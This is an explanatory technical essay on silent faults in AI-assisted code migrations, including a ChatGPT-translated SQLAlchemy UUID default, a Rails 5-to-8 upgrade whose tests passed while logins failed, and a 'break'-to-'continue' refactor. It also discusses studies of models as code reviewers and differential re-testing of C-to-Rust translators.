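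Other faults are in the configuration. Frameworks often connect parts of an application by names written in a settings file, and the compiler doesn't check that the names match. Unit tests tend to bypass these connections because the tester supplies the connected parts by hand. In ScarfBench, Pavuluri and colleagues found that problems with connecting objects, loading classes or using the database caused 4–17% of startup failures in single-layer applications, but 20–39% in complete ones. The second range comes from only 30 migrations per agent, but a larger share makes sense when an application has more parts to connect. Some applications compiled but could not find a class they needed when they ran, probably because a library was missing.

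A migration can also break something outside the program's code. Hong and colleagues had agents move PyCryptodome, a Python encryption library, to a new build tool. Translations by five models each passed 380 of 381 checks and failed the same one, because the finished package had lost its description. Its page on the public index of Python packages would have been blank, and no test of the encryption functions could detect that.

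A busy web application usually runs as several processes, each with its own memory. Whether a fault appears can depend on which process handles a request and what that process has already done.

### One identifier per process

Shrestha's *How a single ChatGPT mistake cost us $10,000+* describes a fault of this kind at a startup that began charging for its product in May 2023. The team had moved its server code from TypeScript to Python. ChatGPT translated the database models, which describe the tables and their columns, from Prisma, a TypeScript database library, to SQLAlchemy, a Python one.

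Each record needed its own identifier, a long random string called a UUID. Going by Shrestha's description, the faulty line and its correction looked roughly like this:

```python
# faulty: Python creates one identifier when the process loads this file
id = Column(String, primary_key=True, default=str(uuid.uuid4()))

# correct: SQLAlchemy calls the function again for each new record
id = Column(String, primary_key=True, default=lambda: str(uuid.uuid4()))
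```

`lambda` turns the code after it into a function, so Python doesn't run that code immediately. SQLAlchemy's *Column INSERT/UPDATE Defaults* explains that `default` accepts a fixed value, such as 12, or a function that SQLAlchemy calls at each insertion. Both lines are therefore valid, but the faulty one gives SQLAlchemy a finished string, which it reuses for every record.

The mistake may have come from copying, like some of the inverted conditions discussed earlier. Prisma models commonly contain `@default(uuid())`, which generates a new identifier for each record. In Python, the same parentheses call the function immediately. The mistake is harder to spot in SQLAlchemy because `default=func.now()` is correct with parentheses. That call builds SQL that the database evaluates at each insertion.

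Some libraries make the mistake easier to catch. SQLModel, which is built on SQLAlchemy, has a separate `default_factory` parameter for this purpose that takes a function. Passing it an identifier that has already been generated would cause an error when the program tried to create a record.

### Why the first subscription worked

The identifier was the table's primary key, which means that the database refuses a second record with the same value. The table follows one process, with invented identifiers:

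| Event | Identifier in this process | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The process starts | `a71c` | |
| A first user subscribes | `a71c` | The database saves the record |
| A second user tries to subscribe | `a71c` | The database rejects the duplicate |
| The team deploys new code, and the process restarts | `e05f` | |
| Another user subscribes | `e05f` | The database saves the record |

The startup ran eight containers with five processes each, so 40 identifiers were available after every deployment. The team deployed 10 to 20 times on a working day, replacing all 40 each time. At night the deployments stopped and the identifiers ran out.

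A rough calculation shows how well this hid the fault. If each request goes to one of the 40 processes at random, a developer who makes five test subscriptions just after a deployment has a 77% chance that all five succeed. If users then keep trying to subscribe, about half the identifiers are used up after 28 attempts, and about 90% after 90 attempts. At that point, a new user's attempt has about a 90% chance of failing.

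The team woke up to more than 40 emails from people who had clicked the subscribe button and seen a loading symbol that never went away. Each day the developers opened a new account and subscribed without trouble. They received almost no complaints during working hours. They took five days to find the fault, reading hundreds of error logs and exchanging long messages with engineers at Stripe, the payment company.

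Shrestha estimates lost sales of $10,000 a month, based on 50 complaint emails a day for five days and a $40 monthly subscription. The estimate is rough, because Shrestha elsewhere puts the daily emails at 30 to 50 and some of the people who complained may have subscribed later, but it also leaves out everyone who gave up without writing.

### When the fault became active

The fault ChatGPT introduced had no effect at first, because the Python code only read from the database and the old TypeScript code still created the records. When the team tried the translation in production, everything it did at the time worked.

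Subscriptions were the first records that the Python code created. The developers wrote the new models by hand but copied the pattern, including its mistake, from the translated ones. More thorough checks of the work the translated code was doing before then would not have revealed the mistake, because the code was not yet creating records.

A very short test would have caught the fault:

```python
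subscribe(user_a)     # succeeds
subscribe(user_b)     # fails, because the identifier already exists
```

The fault appears only when both calls run in the same process and use the same database records. Many test suites clear the database before each test, so a hundred tests that each create one subscription could all pass. Coverage would not reveal the gap, since the first call already runs every line involved.

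This was an early ChatGPT case, from the first few weeks of a company that had few tests and deployed straight to its users. Shrestha calls the practices embarrassing and says the team has since added tests and alerts. The case is not evidence of how often current models make the same mistake, and those models now attempt much larger jobs. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark in which models reimplement working programs in another language, the best model scored 69.83% in October and spent about three hours and twenty minutes on each test.

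### A Rails upgrade with passing tests

*Upgrading Rails 5 to Rails 8 with AI* (Mlowe, 2026) gives a more careful example. End Point Dev, a software consultancy, upgraded the application it uses to record working hours and bill clients. The application was written in Ruby with the web framework Rails, and it moved from Rails 5.0.1 to 8.1.3 and from Ruby 2.4.10 to 3.3.6.

The usual advice is to upgrade Rails one version at a time. Here the old versions had been out of support for years and the original developers had left, so the team created an empty Rails 8 application and moved the old code into it. This avoided the intermediate upgrades, but the team had to deal with every incompatibility at once. The model explained obsolete code and drafted replacements, and Mlowe tested each proposal before accepting it.

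All 142 backend tests passed. The team then started the whole application for the first time, with a database and a real browser, and every request from a logged-in user failed with a server error. Mlowe lists these regressions:

| What went wrong | Cause | Why the tests missed it | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every logged-in request failed | The library that stores login sessions needs a logging method called `silence`. Its old version added this method to Ruby's standard logger, but its new version does not | The logger was set in the development configuration, which the tests don't load | Logging in |
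| Calendar pages failed | Rails had renamed a date-formatting call and later removed the old name | The calendar's date code had no test of its own | Browser check |
| Monthly and billing totals failed | `sum` now starts from the number 0, and Ruby cannot add a time interval to a number | No test requested the totals | Browser check |
| Two reports failed | Rails 8 sends a list of numbers to the database without stating its type, and the database treats it as text | One report had a test, which failed. The other had none | Existing test for one, browser check for the other |
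| Project search failed | Rails now blocks raw SQL in the ordering of results unless a programmer marks it as trusted | No test used that ordering | Browser check |
| Three administration pages showed the text form of an internal object | The team removed `yajl-ruby`, a library that had changed how the standard `JSON.dump` function worked | The only test checked the status code and ignored the body | The pages broke weeks later, after the removal |

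The corrections were tiny. For the login failure, the team replaced `Logger` with `ActiveSupport::Logger`, the Rails version, which has the missing method. For the totals, it gave `sum` an explicit starting value:

```ruby
subitems.sum { |item| Interval.new(item[:total]) }                  # 0 + interval: error
subitems.sum(Interval.new) { |item| Interval.new(item[:total]) }    # interval + interval
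```

The login fault was in settings for developers' own machines, so it might not have reached users. But backend tests usually don't load the production settings either, so they would miss a similar mistake there, which would lock everyone out.

### The test that ignored the body

The last row of the table is the closest to a silent fault. A web server's response has a status code, such as 200 for success, and a body, which holds the content. In outline, with an invented address, the test was:

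```ruby
get "/admin/roles"
expect(response.status).to eq(200)
```

After the team removed `yajl-ruby`, the server still returned status 200, but the body contained a string describing a Ruby object instead of the list the page needed. The test triggered the fault but still passed because it checked the wrong part of the response.

Mlowe had kept `yajl-ruby`, assuming without testing that the application needed it. The pages needed only its side effect on `JSON.dump`, and their code never referred to the library. The team fixed the pages by letting Rails convert the data to JSON.

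### Version changes and model mistakes

Mlowe traces these regressions to changes in Rails, Ruby and other libraries, not to code the model wrote. An exact copy of the old application's code would have produced the first five, and the sixth appeared when the team removed a library. A stronger model might still prevent some of them. The Rails documentation covers the renamed date call, for example, so a model could search for every use of the old name.

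After finding a problem during manual testing, Mlowe tried the same action on the old Rails 5 version. In four cases it failed there too, so the bug was not a regression. Mlowe recorded those bugs separately and left them out of the upgrade, so that reviewers of its 29 commits (sets of saved changes) would see only upgrade work. Keeping them separate also avoids blaming the migration, or the model, for faults that were already there.

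### Four layers of checks

The team ended up with four kinds of check, each of which ran a different part of the application:

| Check | Where it ran | What a pass supported | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load check (`zeitwerk:check`) | The application's code, loaded into one process | Rails could find and load every configured file | Whether any request worked |
| 145 backend tests | Test settings and test database | The behaviour that the tests asserted | Code without tests, and development settings |
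| 18 automated browser tests | Development server, filled database and real browser | The scripted actions, including a real login | Every other page and action |
| 74-item browser checklist | The same running application, with a disposable database | Important tasks, judged by a visible result | Anything not listed, and exact figures where nobody had prepared data with a known answer |

The load check and the backend tests both passed while nobody could log in. Both results were correct, since the files did load and the tested functions did work under test settings. A passing test is evidence only about the code it ran, in the environment where it ran, and about the results it checked.

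A single login on the development server exposed the login fault at once. Another 1,000 backend tests in their existing environment would have missed it, because none would have loaded the faulty setting. The 18 browser tests also logged in, so they could pass only after the team corrected the fault.

Catching the other failures required better tests more than a different environment. Mlowe says ordinary backend tests would have caught the faults in the calendar, totals, reports and search. The team added three tests for failures it had found in the browser, which brought the total from 142 to 145.

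### The browser checklist

The first live run revealed the most obvious failures. Working through the checklist then turned up a crash in a billing report, broken PDF files and more uses of the removed date call, all on pages that no automated test visited.

Mlowe drafted the 74 checks with a model and reviewed each one. They concentrate on the mistakes that would cost the business most, such as errors in hours, money and access. Every check states a result that a person can see, and whoever runs it records what happened and takes a screenshot. Any server error or browser console error counts as a failure, even if the page looks right. Some examples, shortened:

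| Action | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Log in with a wrong password | The login page stays open and shows an error |
| Open an administration page as an ordinary user | The application refuses access |
| Click a day in the calendar | The entries for that date appear |
| Delete one entry | The number of entries falls by exactly one |
| Generate a report | The rows add up to the total shown |

The second check is the most relevant to an inverted condition. If the application had reversed its test for administrators, an ordinary user would get in and the check would fail. A checklist of only tasks that should succeed could miss a rule that lets too many people in.

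The report check is weaker because the rows would still add up to the total if the application halved every hourly rate. Detecting this error requires a known correct figure, calculated separately or taken from the old application.

On this project, both a person and a model carried out the checks. People often stop doing manual checks like these because they take hours, but a model that can operate a browser makes them easier to repeat. Mlowe believes AI made the upgrade faster but has no measurement, because nobody did the same work without it.

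### Which faults better testing can catch

In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017), Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues looked at why faults in ordinary software escape testing. They studied 119 bug reports from users of five applications, including OpenOffice and several add-ons for the programming tool Eclipse. They judged 70% of the faults inherently hard to find before release and attributed the rest to "bad testing".

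Most of the hard faults appeared only under a specific combination of conditions, and there were far too many combinations to test. Others depended on conditions that nobody had documented, such as a folder name ending in a space. A few were impossible to test for at the time. For example, EclipseLink, a tool for storing Java objects in a database, silently ignored any class that used lambda expressions, which Java 8 introduced after the developers had written EclipseLink.

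Something outside the program, most often a file or another resource, played a part in 78% of the hard faults. In 53% of them, the program kept running and showed no sign that a user would recognise as a failure. The true share is probably higher, since users can report only the problems they notice. These figures come from a small sample of older, human-written software, and the researchers relied on their own judgement to distinguish hard faults from bad testing.

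By that standard, most of the faults in the two migrations came from weak testing. The startup could have tested two subscriptions in a row, and End Point Dev its calendar. The ChartMuseum upload fault described earlier is closer to the kind that is hard to catch with tests, because it depended on a framework detail that the test writers did not know.

Data from real use can help with the harder faults. Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Software in Production Environments with Data from the Field*, adapted the test suites of two Java libraries to run on such data. The adapted tests ran the faulty code for 64% of the faults that the original suites missed, and exposed 33% of the failures. A gap between those figures is expected because running the faulty code is only the first of the four steps to detecting a fault.

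A migration team can collect this kind of data while the old system is still in use, but recorded requests alone will not reproduce everything. Pavuluri and colleagues tested complete, running applications, but their tests do not check for slowdowns, unreleased resources, or race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Faults like these may appear only under real load, which is one reason teams release a translation in stages.

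## Why people and models miss the fault when reading

A reviewer can notice a wrong condition even if no test would ever reach it, but reviewers often miss such mistakes. They missed one before an outage in July 2025 at sketch.dev, a service for programming with AI agents. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes how a model that was refactoring the service's code (reorganising it without changing what it does) moved a block from one file to another and changed a `break` to a `continue`. An error that the program should only have logged then sent it into an endless loop, and the system crashed.

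### One changed word among moved lines

Inside a loop, `break` ends the loop and `continue` starts the next pass. With invented names, the fault looks like this:

```python
while True:
    page = fetch_next()
    if page.failed:
        log(page.error)
        break              # the moved copy had "continue"
    save(page)
    if page.is_last:
        break
```

A failed request ends the loop with `break`, but with `continue` the program retries immediately and loops forever if the request keeps failing. The two versions behave the same as long as every request succeeds. The symptoms didn't point to the cause either, and the developers first suspected their database queries.

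Reviewers usually read a change as a diff, a list of the lines it removes (marked with a minus) and the lines it adds (marked with a plus). If the model had edited the line in place, the diff would have been hard to misread:

```diff
-        break
+        continue
```

But an ordinary diff shows moved code as a deletion in one file and an addition in another:

```diff
  old_file.py
-    if page.failed:
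-        log(page.error)
-        break
  new_file.py
+    if page.failed:
+        log(page.error)
+        continue
```

A diff marks every moved line, whether or not its wording changed, and the old and new copies may be hundreds of lines apart. A reviewer who recognises the block as moved code will be tempted to skim it, because code that a person cuts and pastes arrives unchanged. But a model often writes the block out again, and it can change any word in the process.

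### Comparing code in two languages

The sketch.dev change was still easier to review than a translation. Both copies were in the same language, so a tool that matches moved lines could have highlighted the one word that differed. In a translation, nearly every line differs even when the code is correct, so the reviewer has to work out what each version does and compare the two.

Where the text does match, the match can be misleading. In the access rule, the fault is the one part that the translator failed to change:

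```python
return admin or (has_link and expires_at >= now)            # allow
return not admin and (not has_link or expires_at >= now)    # refuse, faulty
```

A reviewer who compares the translated line with the original finds `expires_at >= now` in both, so the translation looks accurate. The error is even harder to spot when an attention mask is passed unchanged to a function that uses the opposite convention. If the migration stays within Python, the diff may not mark the line that builds the mask.

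Negation adds to the reviewer's work. To check the `refuse` rule, they have to remember that true now means "no entry", apply each `not`, and combine the results. The mistake is obvious when the rule is put into words: refuse anyone who is not an administrator and who has either no link or a link that is still valid.

Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked people with programming experience to predict the exact output of ten short Python programs, which came in slightly different versions. Seemingly trivial differences in notation had large effects on accuracy and speed. Experience usually helped, but it could hurt performance considerably when related lines did not fit together as the reader assumed.

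That is only indirect evidence about inverted conditions, because the study was about notation in general, but it suggests how an expert might approve the faulty rule. Someone who has read many access checks is used to seeing `expires_at >= now` in them and may not check which way round this one works.

### What human reviewers find

Earlier research on code review, which Yang, He and colleagues (2026) summarise in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gives several reasons to expect reviewers to miss faults in translated code. Review does seem to help, since software whose changes get more review participation has fewer defects after release. But most issues reviewers raise are about how easy the code will be to maintain, not whether it works. Larger changes get a smaller share of useful comments, and changes that mix several purposes are harder to review. Defects are also much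 harder to find when a reviewer has to read code elsewhere to understand them.

A framework migration has all of these problems. It is usually large, it mixes program code with tests and build settings, and its correctness depends on the conventions of two frameworks whose code is not part of the change.

Models can give reviewers more work by changing more code than necessary. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) compared how people and three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5.1, fixed faulty solutions to programming-contest problems. The models tended to change more lines and sometimes wrote an entirely new solution. If a translation agent does the same when it repairs a failing test, reviewers have to check the unrelated edits too.

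*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) gives an example in which the extra edits did harm. A program that read messages from devices that report their position needed one new check, to make sure at least two bytes were left before it read a two-byte status code. The model added six checks. One made the program skip the four-byte time value if fewer than four bytes were left. When two or three bytes remained, the program skipped the time but then read those bytes as the status, and recorded a wrong position. All the tests passed because none used a message cut short at that point. A reviewer would have had to judge six plausible checks instead of one.

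### Asking a model whether two programs agree

A model can do the reading instead. The task closest to reviewing a translation is identifying "equivalent mutants" in mutation testing, which are planted changes that don't affect what the program does. No test can catch them, so testers want to leave them out of the mutation score. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models a method and a slightly altered copy and had them decide whether the two always produce the same output. The study used 3,302 pairs in Java and 1,088 in C, half for training and half for testing.

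Six of the 13 models, all old and including GPT-4 and Llama 3, answered from a prompt. Without worked examples, they did little better than guessing. Averaged over the equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, they were right 50–61% of the time in Java and 51–56% in C, while always giving the same answer would score 50%. Small models that the researchers trained for the task did much better, with top scores of 83% in Java and 94% in C, but their training and test pairs came from the same 37 programs, so they may do less well on unfamiliar code.

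The researchers then sorted 129 wrong answers by cause. These seem to come from the trained models, not the prompted ones.

| What the model got wrong | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Side effects of operators such as `++` and `--` | 37 |
| Comparisons that only partly overlap, such as `>=` and `==` | 33 |
| Facts that earlier lines of the method had established | 32 |
| Different calculations that give the same result | 19 |
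| A comparison replaced by its opposite, such as `>=` by `<` | 4 |
| A comparison pointing the other way, such as `>=` and `<=` | 4 |

The paper calls the fifth kind "logical complement confusion". In those four cases, the model judged an inverted condition to be unchanged. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, especially since we don't know how many pairs contained such an inversion. Still, it is mildly encouraging that so few of the errors involved complete inversions.

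A translation is a harder test, though, because the two versions are usually in different languages and the opposite operator is sometimes correct. A model that has learned to treat `<` in place of `>=` as a fault would reject the correct version of the `refuse` rule.

### False alarms

False alarms matter as much as missed faults, because a reviewer that called every condition wrong would catch every inversion but be useless. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured what happens when a model acts on false alarms. They took 40 solutions to each of 20 programming-contest problems, some correct and some not, and had a model look for bugs and fix them. They then gave the result back to the model for another round, without telling it about the earlier changes.

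The table shows how often a single round turned a wrong program into a right one, or the reverse. Every run in the table began with a correct program, so the model itself had broken any program that was wrong.

| Model | How it made changes | Wrong program repaired (%) | Right program broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One fix at a time | 6.2 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file rewritten | 4.0 | 16.5 |
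| Qwen2.5-7B | One fix at a time | 4.1 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole file rewritten | 1.6 | 9.9 |

The balance was better in one set of runs that began with a faulty program. When Gemini rewrote the whole file, it repaired 10.1% of wrong versions per round and broke 7.3% of right ones. In some runs, the model kept making and undoing the same change, and a few of these cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one.

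The researchers also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracked whether the model believed the code had a bug. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, so it no longer broke correct programs or repaired faulty ones.

Both models are small and worked without tests, so these rates are weak evidence about current coding agents. A model could still make the same kind of mistake when translating code. It could wrongly treat the correct `<` in `refuse` as an error and "restore" the original `>=`, which would create the inverted condition.

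### Current models as code reviewers

The best recent figures come from CRBugBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft. It contains 1,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half the cases, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged into the main code, while in the rest the bug was merged with the change. An agent received the project, the change and its description, but was not told that there was a bug. It listed its comments in order of importance, and three other models judged whether any of the first five described the known bug.

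| Model | Bugs that a human reviewer had caught (%) | Bugs found after merging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1 | 36.4 |

The last column is more relevant because those bugs had already escaped human review. Opus 5 found almost two-thirds of them, at about $3 and 11 minutes per change. Across both groups, it found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

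The benchmark does not count false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and the scores don't measure whether the comments that didn't identify a known bug were correct. The benchmark also includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

The agents did up to 25.5% worse on another 800 changes from two very large private codebases at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. In the open-source results, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff, and they fell as changes became larger or mixed more kinds of file. By these measures, a translation should be hard to review, although its reviewer can compare it with the original program and the agents in this study had no such reference.

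When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across six leading models, 95.6% of runs opened the right file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. The agents spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. Running the code helped Opus 5 find a few bugs that other models missed.

Results were much worse in an earlier benchmark, *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), where eight models detected only 15–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests. Part of the gap is due to what each study counted. Yang and colleagues kept only confirmed bugs, because human comments also include matters of taste and miss valid points. Kumar's result is therefore weaker evidence about whether models find faults. The study is still useful as a warning, because all eight models did worse when the prompt included more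 of the surrounding code.

People and models each find some bugs that the other misses. Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would find 82.1% of the bugs. That figure depends on the benchmark's design, which fixes the human share at half of the bugs. The calculation then adds the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 finds. Giving a person the model's comments may also help less than this sum suggests. In a controlled experiment that the paper cites, expert developers who had a model's review found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

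### Comments that describe what the code should do

The failure most like an unnoticed inversion came from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A condition in the code was wrong, but the comment and the description of the change both stated what it was supposed to do. Every model that reviewed the change approved the condition. In another task, from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

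Translations are likely to cause this problem often. Translators usually carry comments over from the original, where they were accurate:

```python
# Refuse users whose link has expired.
def refuse(admin, has_link, expires_at, now):
    return not admin and (not has_link or expires_at >= now)
```

A comment can describe the right behaviour while the code does the opposite. A reviewer who reads the comment first may then believe the next line does what the comment says. The function name, formatting and change description can all be sound too, since a model that gets one operator wrong may write everything else well. A team could remove the comments before asking a model to review the code, so that it has to work out the behaviour from the code alone.

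### Reviewing twice as many changes

When models write more code, people have less time to read each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

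The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 21 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 84 |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after. Some may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but an approval without a comment doesn't show whether they did.

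Reviewers at this company seem to have looked less closely at code in general, rather than trusting AI-written code too easily. After adjusting for size, author and month, AI-authored changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to merging.

### What a steady share of reverts can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that cancel earlier ones, fell slightly. One would expect it to rise if reviewers were letting many more faults through. Developers also did not become more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is a fair objection to the claim that AI-written code is causing a wave of obvious failures.

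However, reverts are a poor measure of silent faults, because someone has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of correcting it. The startup with the repeated identifiers could fix its fault by correcting a line, which would not count as a revert. The inverted access rule would probably be noticed quickly, because users with valid links would complain. But if a fault only let in people who should be refused, they would have little reason to report it.

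Growth in the number of changes also lowers the share of reverts a little. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, always a month later. If there are 1,000 changes every month, 20 of them are reverts, or 2%. If the number of changes grows by 10% a month, those 20 reverts are among 1,100 changes, so the share drops to 1.8% although the code is no better.

He and colleagues also estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, AI multiplied the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests of all kinds. The additional fixes may have repaired old problems or new ones, and the researchers had no records to show which.

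The study is also about ordinary development, where most changes are small enough to undo. After a migration, other developers build on the translated code, and the team may shut down the old system. If a fault surfaces six months later, the team will correct it rather than revert the migration, because reverting is no longer practical.

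## Running the original and the translation on the same inputs

As long as the original program still runs, a team can use differential testing, which means giving the original and the translation the same inputs and comparing the results, instead of having a reviewer work out what both programs do by reading them. The original's output serves as the right answer for each input, which someone has to supply in ordinary testing. A script can therefore generate as many tests as there is time to run, including tests with inputs nobody had considered.

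### The procedure

1. Generate an input.
2. Run both programs on it, starting from the same state.
3. Normalise the results, which means removing differences that do not matter, such as the time in a log message.
4. Compare everything that remains, including printed text, exit codes, files and stored data.
5. If the results differ, shrink the input for as long as the difference persists.
6. Find the cause in the code.

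In the access rule, for example, the original `allow` returns true for users who may enter, while the translated `refuse` returns true for users who may not.

```python
from itertools import product

now = 100
for admin, has_link, expires_at in product([True, False], [True, False], [99, 100, 101]):
    old = allow(admin, has_link, expires_at, now)
    new = not refuse(admin, has_link, expires_at, now)
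    if old != new:
        print(admin, has_link, expires_at)
```

The loop tries twelve inputs, including links that expire at exactly the current time, so it finds both mistakes discussed earlier. The two versions differ on three inputs when the comparison is inverted and on one when `<=` replaces `<`.

The script still depends on a person deciding to put `not` in front of `refuse`. Without it, a correct translation would differ from the original on all twelve inputs and the faulty one on only nine, so the faulty one would look better. A team can avoid this by comparing the whole application's behavior, since a web server either sends the document or doesn't, whether the function returns true to allow access or to refuse it.

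Shrinking the input saves a lot of reading. Suppose the original and translated parsers give different results on a 4,000-line file. A script deletes half the lines, runs both parsers again, and keeps the deletion if the results still differ. Repeating this with smaller deletions might leave only `a,,b`, which makes the cause fairly obvious.

One fault can cause failures on many inputs, so Hassnain counted each fault in the Rust code only once. For example, the libcsv fault that confused missing fields with empty ones accounted for 12 differing results out of 360.

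### Choosing the inputs

Boundary values are an easy place to start. Hassnain's scripts gave each integer argument its minimum and maximum values, the powers of two, and the numbers one above and one below each power. They ran command-line tools with every option alone and in pairs, on empty files, very large files, files full of unusual characters, a missing file, and a directory.

Fuzzing means generating large numbers of inputs, often by randomly changing earlier ones. Many fuzzers keep a changed input if it makes the program run code that no earlier input reached. Purely random text is a poor test of most programs, because the original and the translation both reject it immediately and so agree. Fuzzers for structured data avoid this by following a grammar, a set of rules for valid input.

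Recorded traffic contains combinations that a script's author might not think of, but most of it is common requests. Even a large set of inputs can miss an error if it leaves out one kind of input, as happened with the translated Zopfli, which failed on empty input.

### Deciding which differences matter

Floating-point results can differ even when both programs are right, because computers round after each step. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Parallel programs often add numbers in a different order, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, offer three ways to measure the gap between two lists of numbers, x and y:

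```text
L1 norm:   |x1 − y1| + |x2 − y2| + ...
L2 norm:   √( (x1 − y1)² + (x2 − y2)² + ... )
Max norm:  the largest |xi − yi|
```

The choice of norm can determine whether a fault shows up. If an output has a million values and each is off by 0.000001, the L1 norm of the difference is 1. If one value is off by 0.5 and the rest match, the L1 norm is 0.5, so a limit between the two would flag the harmless rounding and miss the real error. The max norm ranks the two cases correctly because it is 0.000001 for the rounding and 0.5 for the error.

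The order of results causes a similar problem. If a program may return its results in any order, the script can sort both lists before comparing them. But if users rely on the order, sorting would hide the error in a translation that returns the latest deadline first instead of the earliest.

Some values, such as times and random identifiers, change from run to run. To find them, a tester can run the original twice. The script can then ignore any values that differed between those two runs when it compares the translation with the original, but it will miss real faults in those values.

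For C programs, the comparison also has to allow for undefined behaviour. Hassnain's rule for this, described earlier, includes running the C code under several compiler settings. This helps because the checking tools miss some reads of uninitialised memory, and the value read may change with the optimisation level.

Hassnain began with 180 candidate defects and excluded 20, leaving 160. Twelve of those excluded appeared only where the C code's behavior was undefined or where the input broke a requirement stated in the original. Hassnain excluded three more under narrower rules added after seeing the cases. Another four were hangs or failed builds, and one had no cause that Hassnain could confirm.

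The rule can exclude serious failures. One translation of `uniq`, a tool that removes repeated lines, crashes. On every input it reads, the C version adds zero to a null pointer. The 2017 C standard leaves that operation undefined, so the crash doesn't count under the rule, though most users would say it should.

### Eleven translators re-tested

Systems that use LLMs to translate C into Rust usually include their own check, such as a fuzzer or a set of tests, and report the share of translations that pass it as their success rate. Hassnain's November 2026 study examined how well passing these checks indicates that a translation is correct.

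Hassnain found 34 such systems. Twenty-five of them run test inputs in their repair loop, but only six of those report results on held-out inputs, and two of the six do so for only part of their evaluation. Only one of the 34, Heimdall, had tested its check on translations known to be wrong. Eleven had released both the original C and their Rust translations in a form others could run, and Hassnain re-tested all eleven.

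| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defects found | Defective ones its own check had accepted | Planted faults the re-test caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 functions | 48 | 50 | 48 | at least 60–78 |
| FLOURINE | 286 files | 6 | 4 | 0 | 88 |
| RustAssure | 2 functions, 2 libraries | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| C2SaferRust | 4 tools | 3 | 9 | 3 | 20 |
| Syzygy | 1 program | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
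| RustMap | 94 programs | 14 | 17 | 1 | – |
| His2Trans | 8 libraries | 2 | 6 | 2 | 53 |
| SACTOR | 34 translations | 5 | 5 | 5 | at most 63 |
| PtrTrans | 1 library | 1 | 1 | 0 | 91 |
| ACTOR | 149 programs and libraries | 36 | 57 | 26 | at least 42 |
| AdaTrans | 100 programs | 9 | 9 | 1 | at least 75 |

All eleven had released defective translations. Of the 160 defects, 93 caused a wrong output or a crash on ordinary input. Another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme input, and in most of the rest, the Rust followed a bug fix that the C lacked.

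The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, and 56 of those 86 contained an outright error. For 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the original and the translation on an input that exposes the defect. The other 40 translations are marked zero, which can mean that the check rejected the translation or that the release recorded no verdict.

VERT strongly affects that last figure because it supplied 48 of the 81. Part of its check was a formal verifier that never reached the comparison. Without VERT, the figure is 33 of 38, so the pattern still holds for the other systems. The main weakness was in the inputs. For the four Unix tools from C2SaferRust, Hassnain ran 8,574 cases, while the system's own check had run 47.

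Three of the other five accepted translations passed because the check covered only part of the output. The translated `head` loses 4,095 bytes of the file used in its acceptance test. The test doesn't detect the loss because it sends the output to `/dev/full`, a special file that rejects all data, and checks only the exit status and the error message.

Checks that compared complete outputs did well on the inputs they ran. ACTOR's recorded inputs exposed defects only in translations ACTOR had already rejected. FLOURINE's fuzzer rejected all six of its defective files, but the release included them anyway. The release included the model's first attempt instead of the later one that had passed for 20 of its 286 files.

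These results don't give a fault rate for current models. Some of the systems date from 2024, and the translations range from functions that read a single field to whole compression programs. The study covers only systems that published runnable code, so it doesn't show whether the other 23 systems did better or worse.

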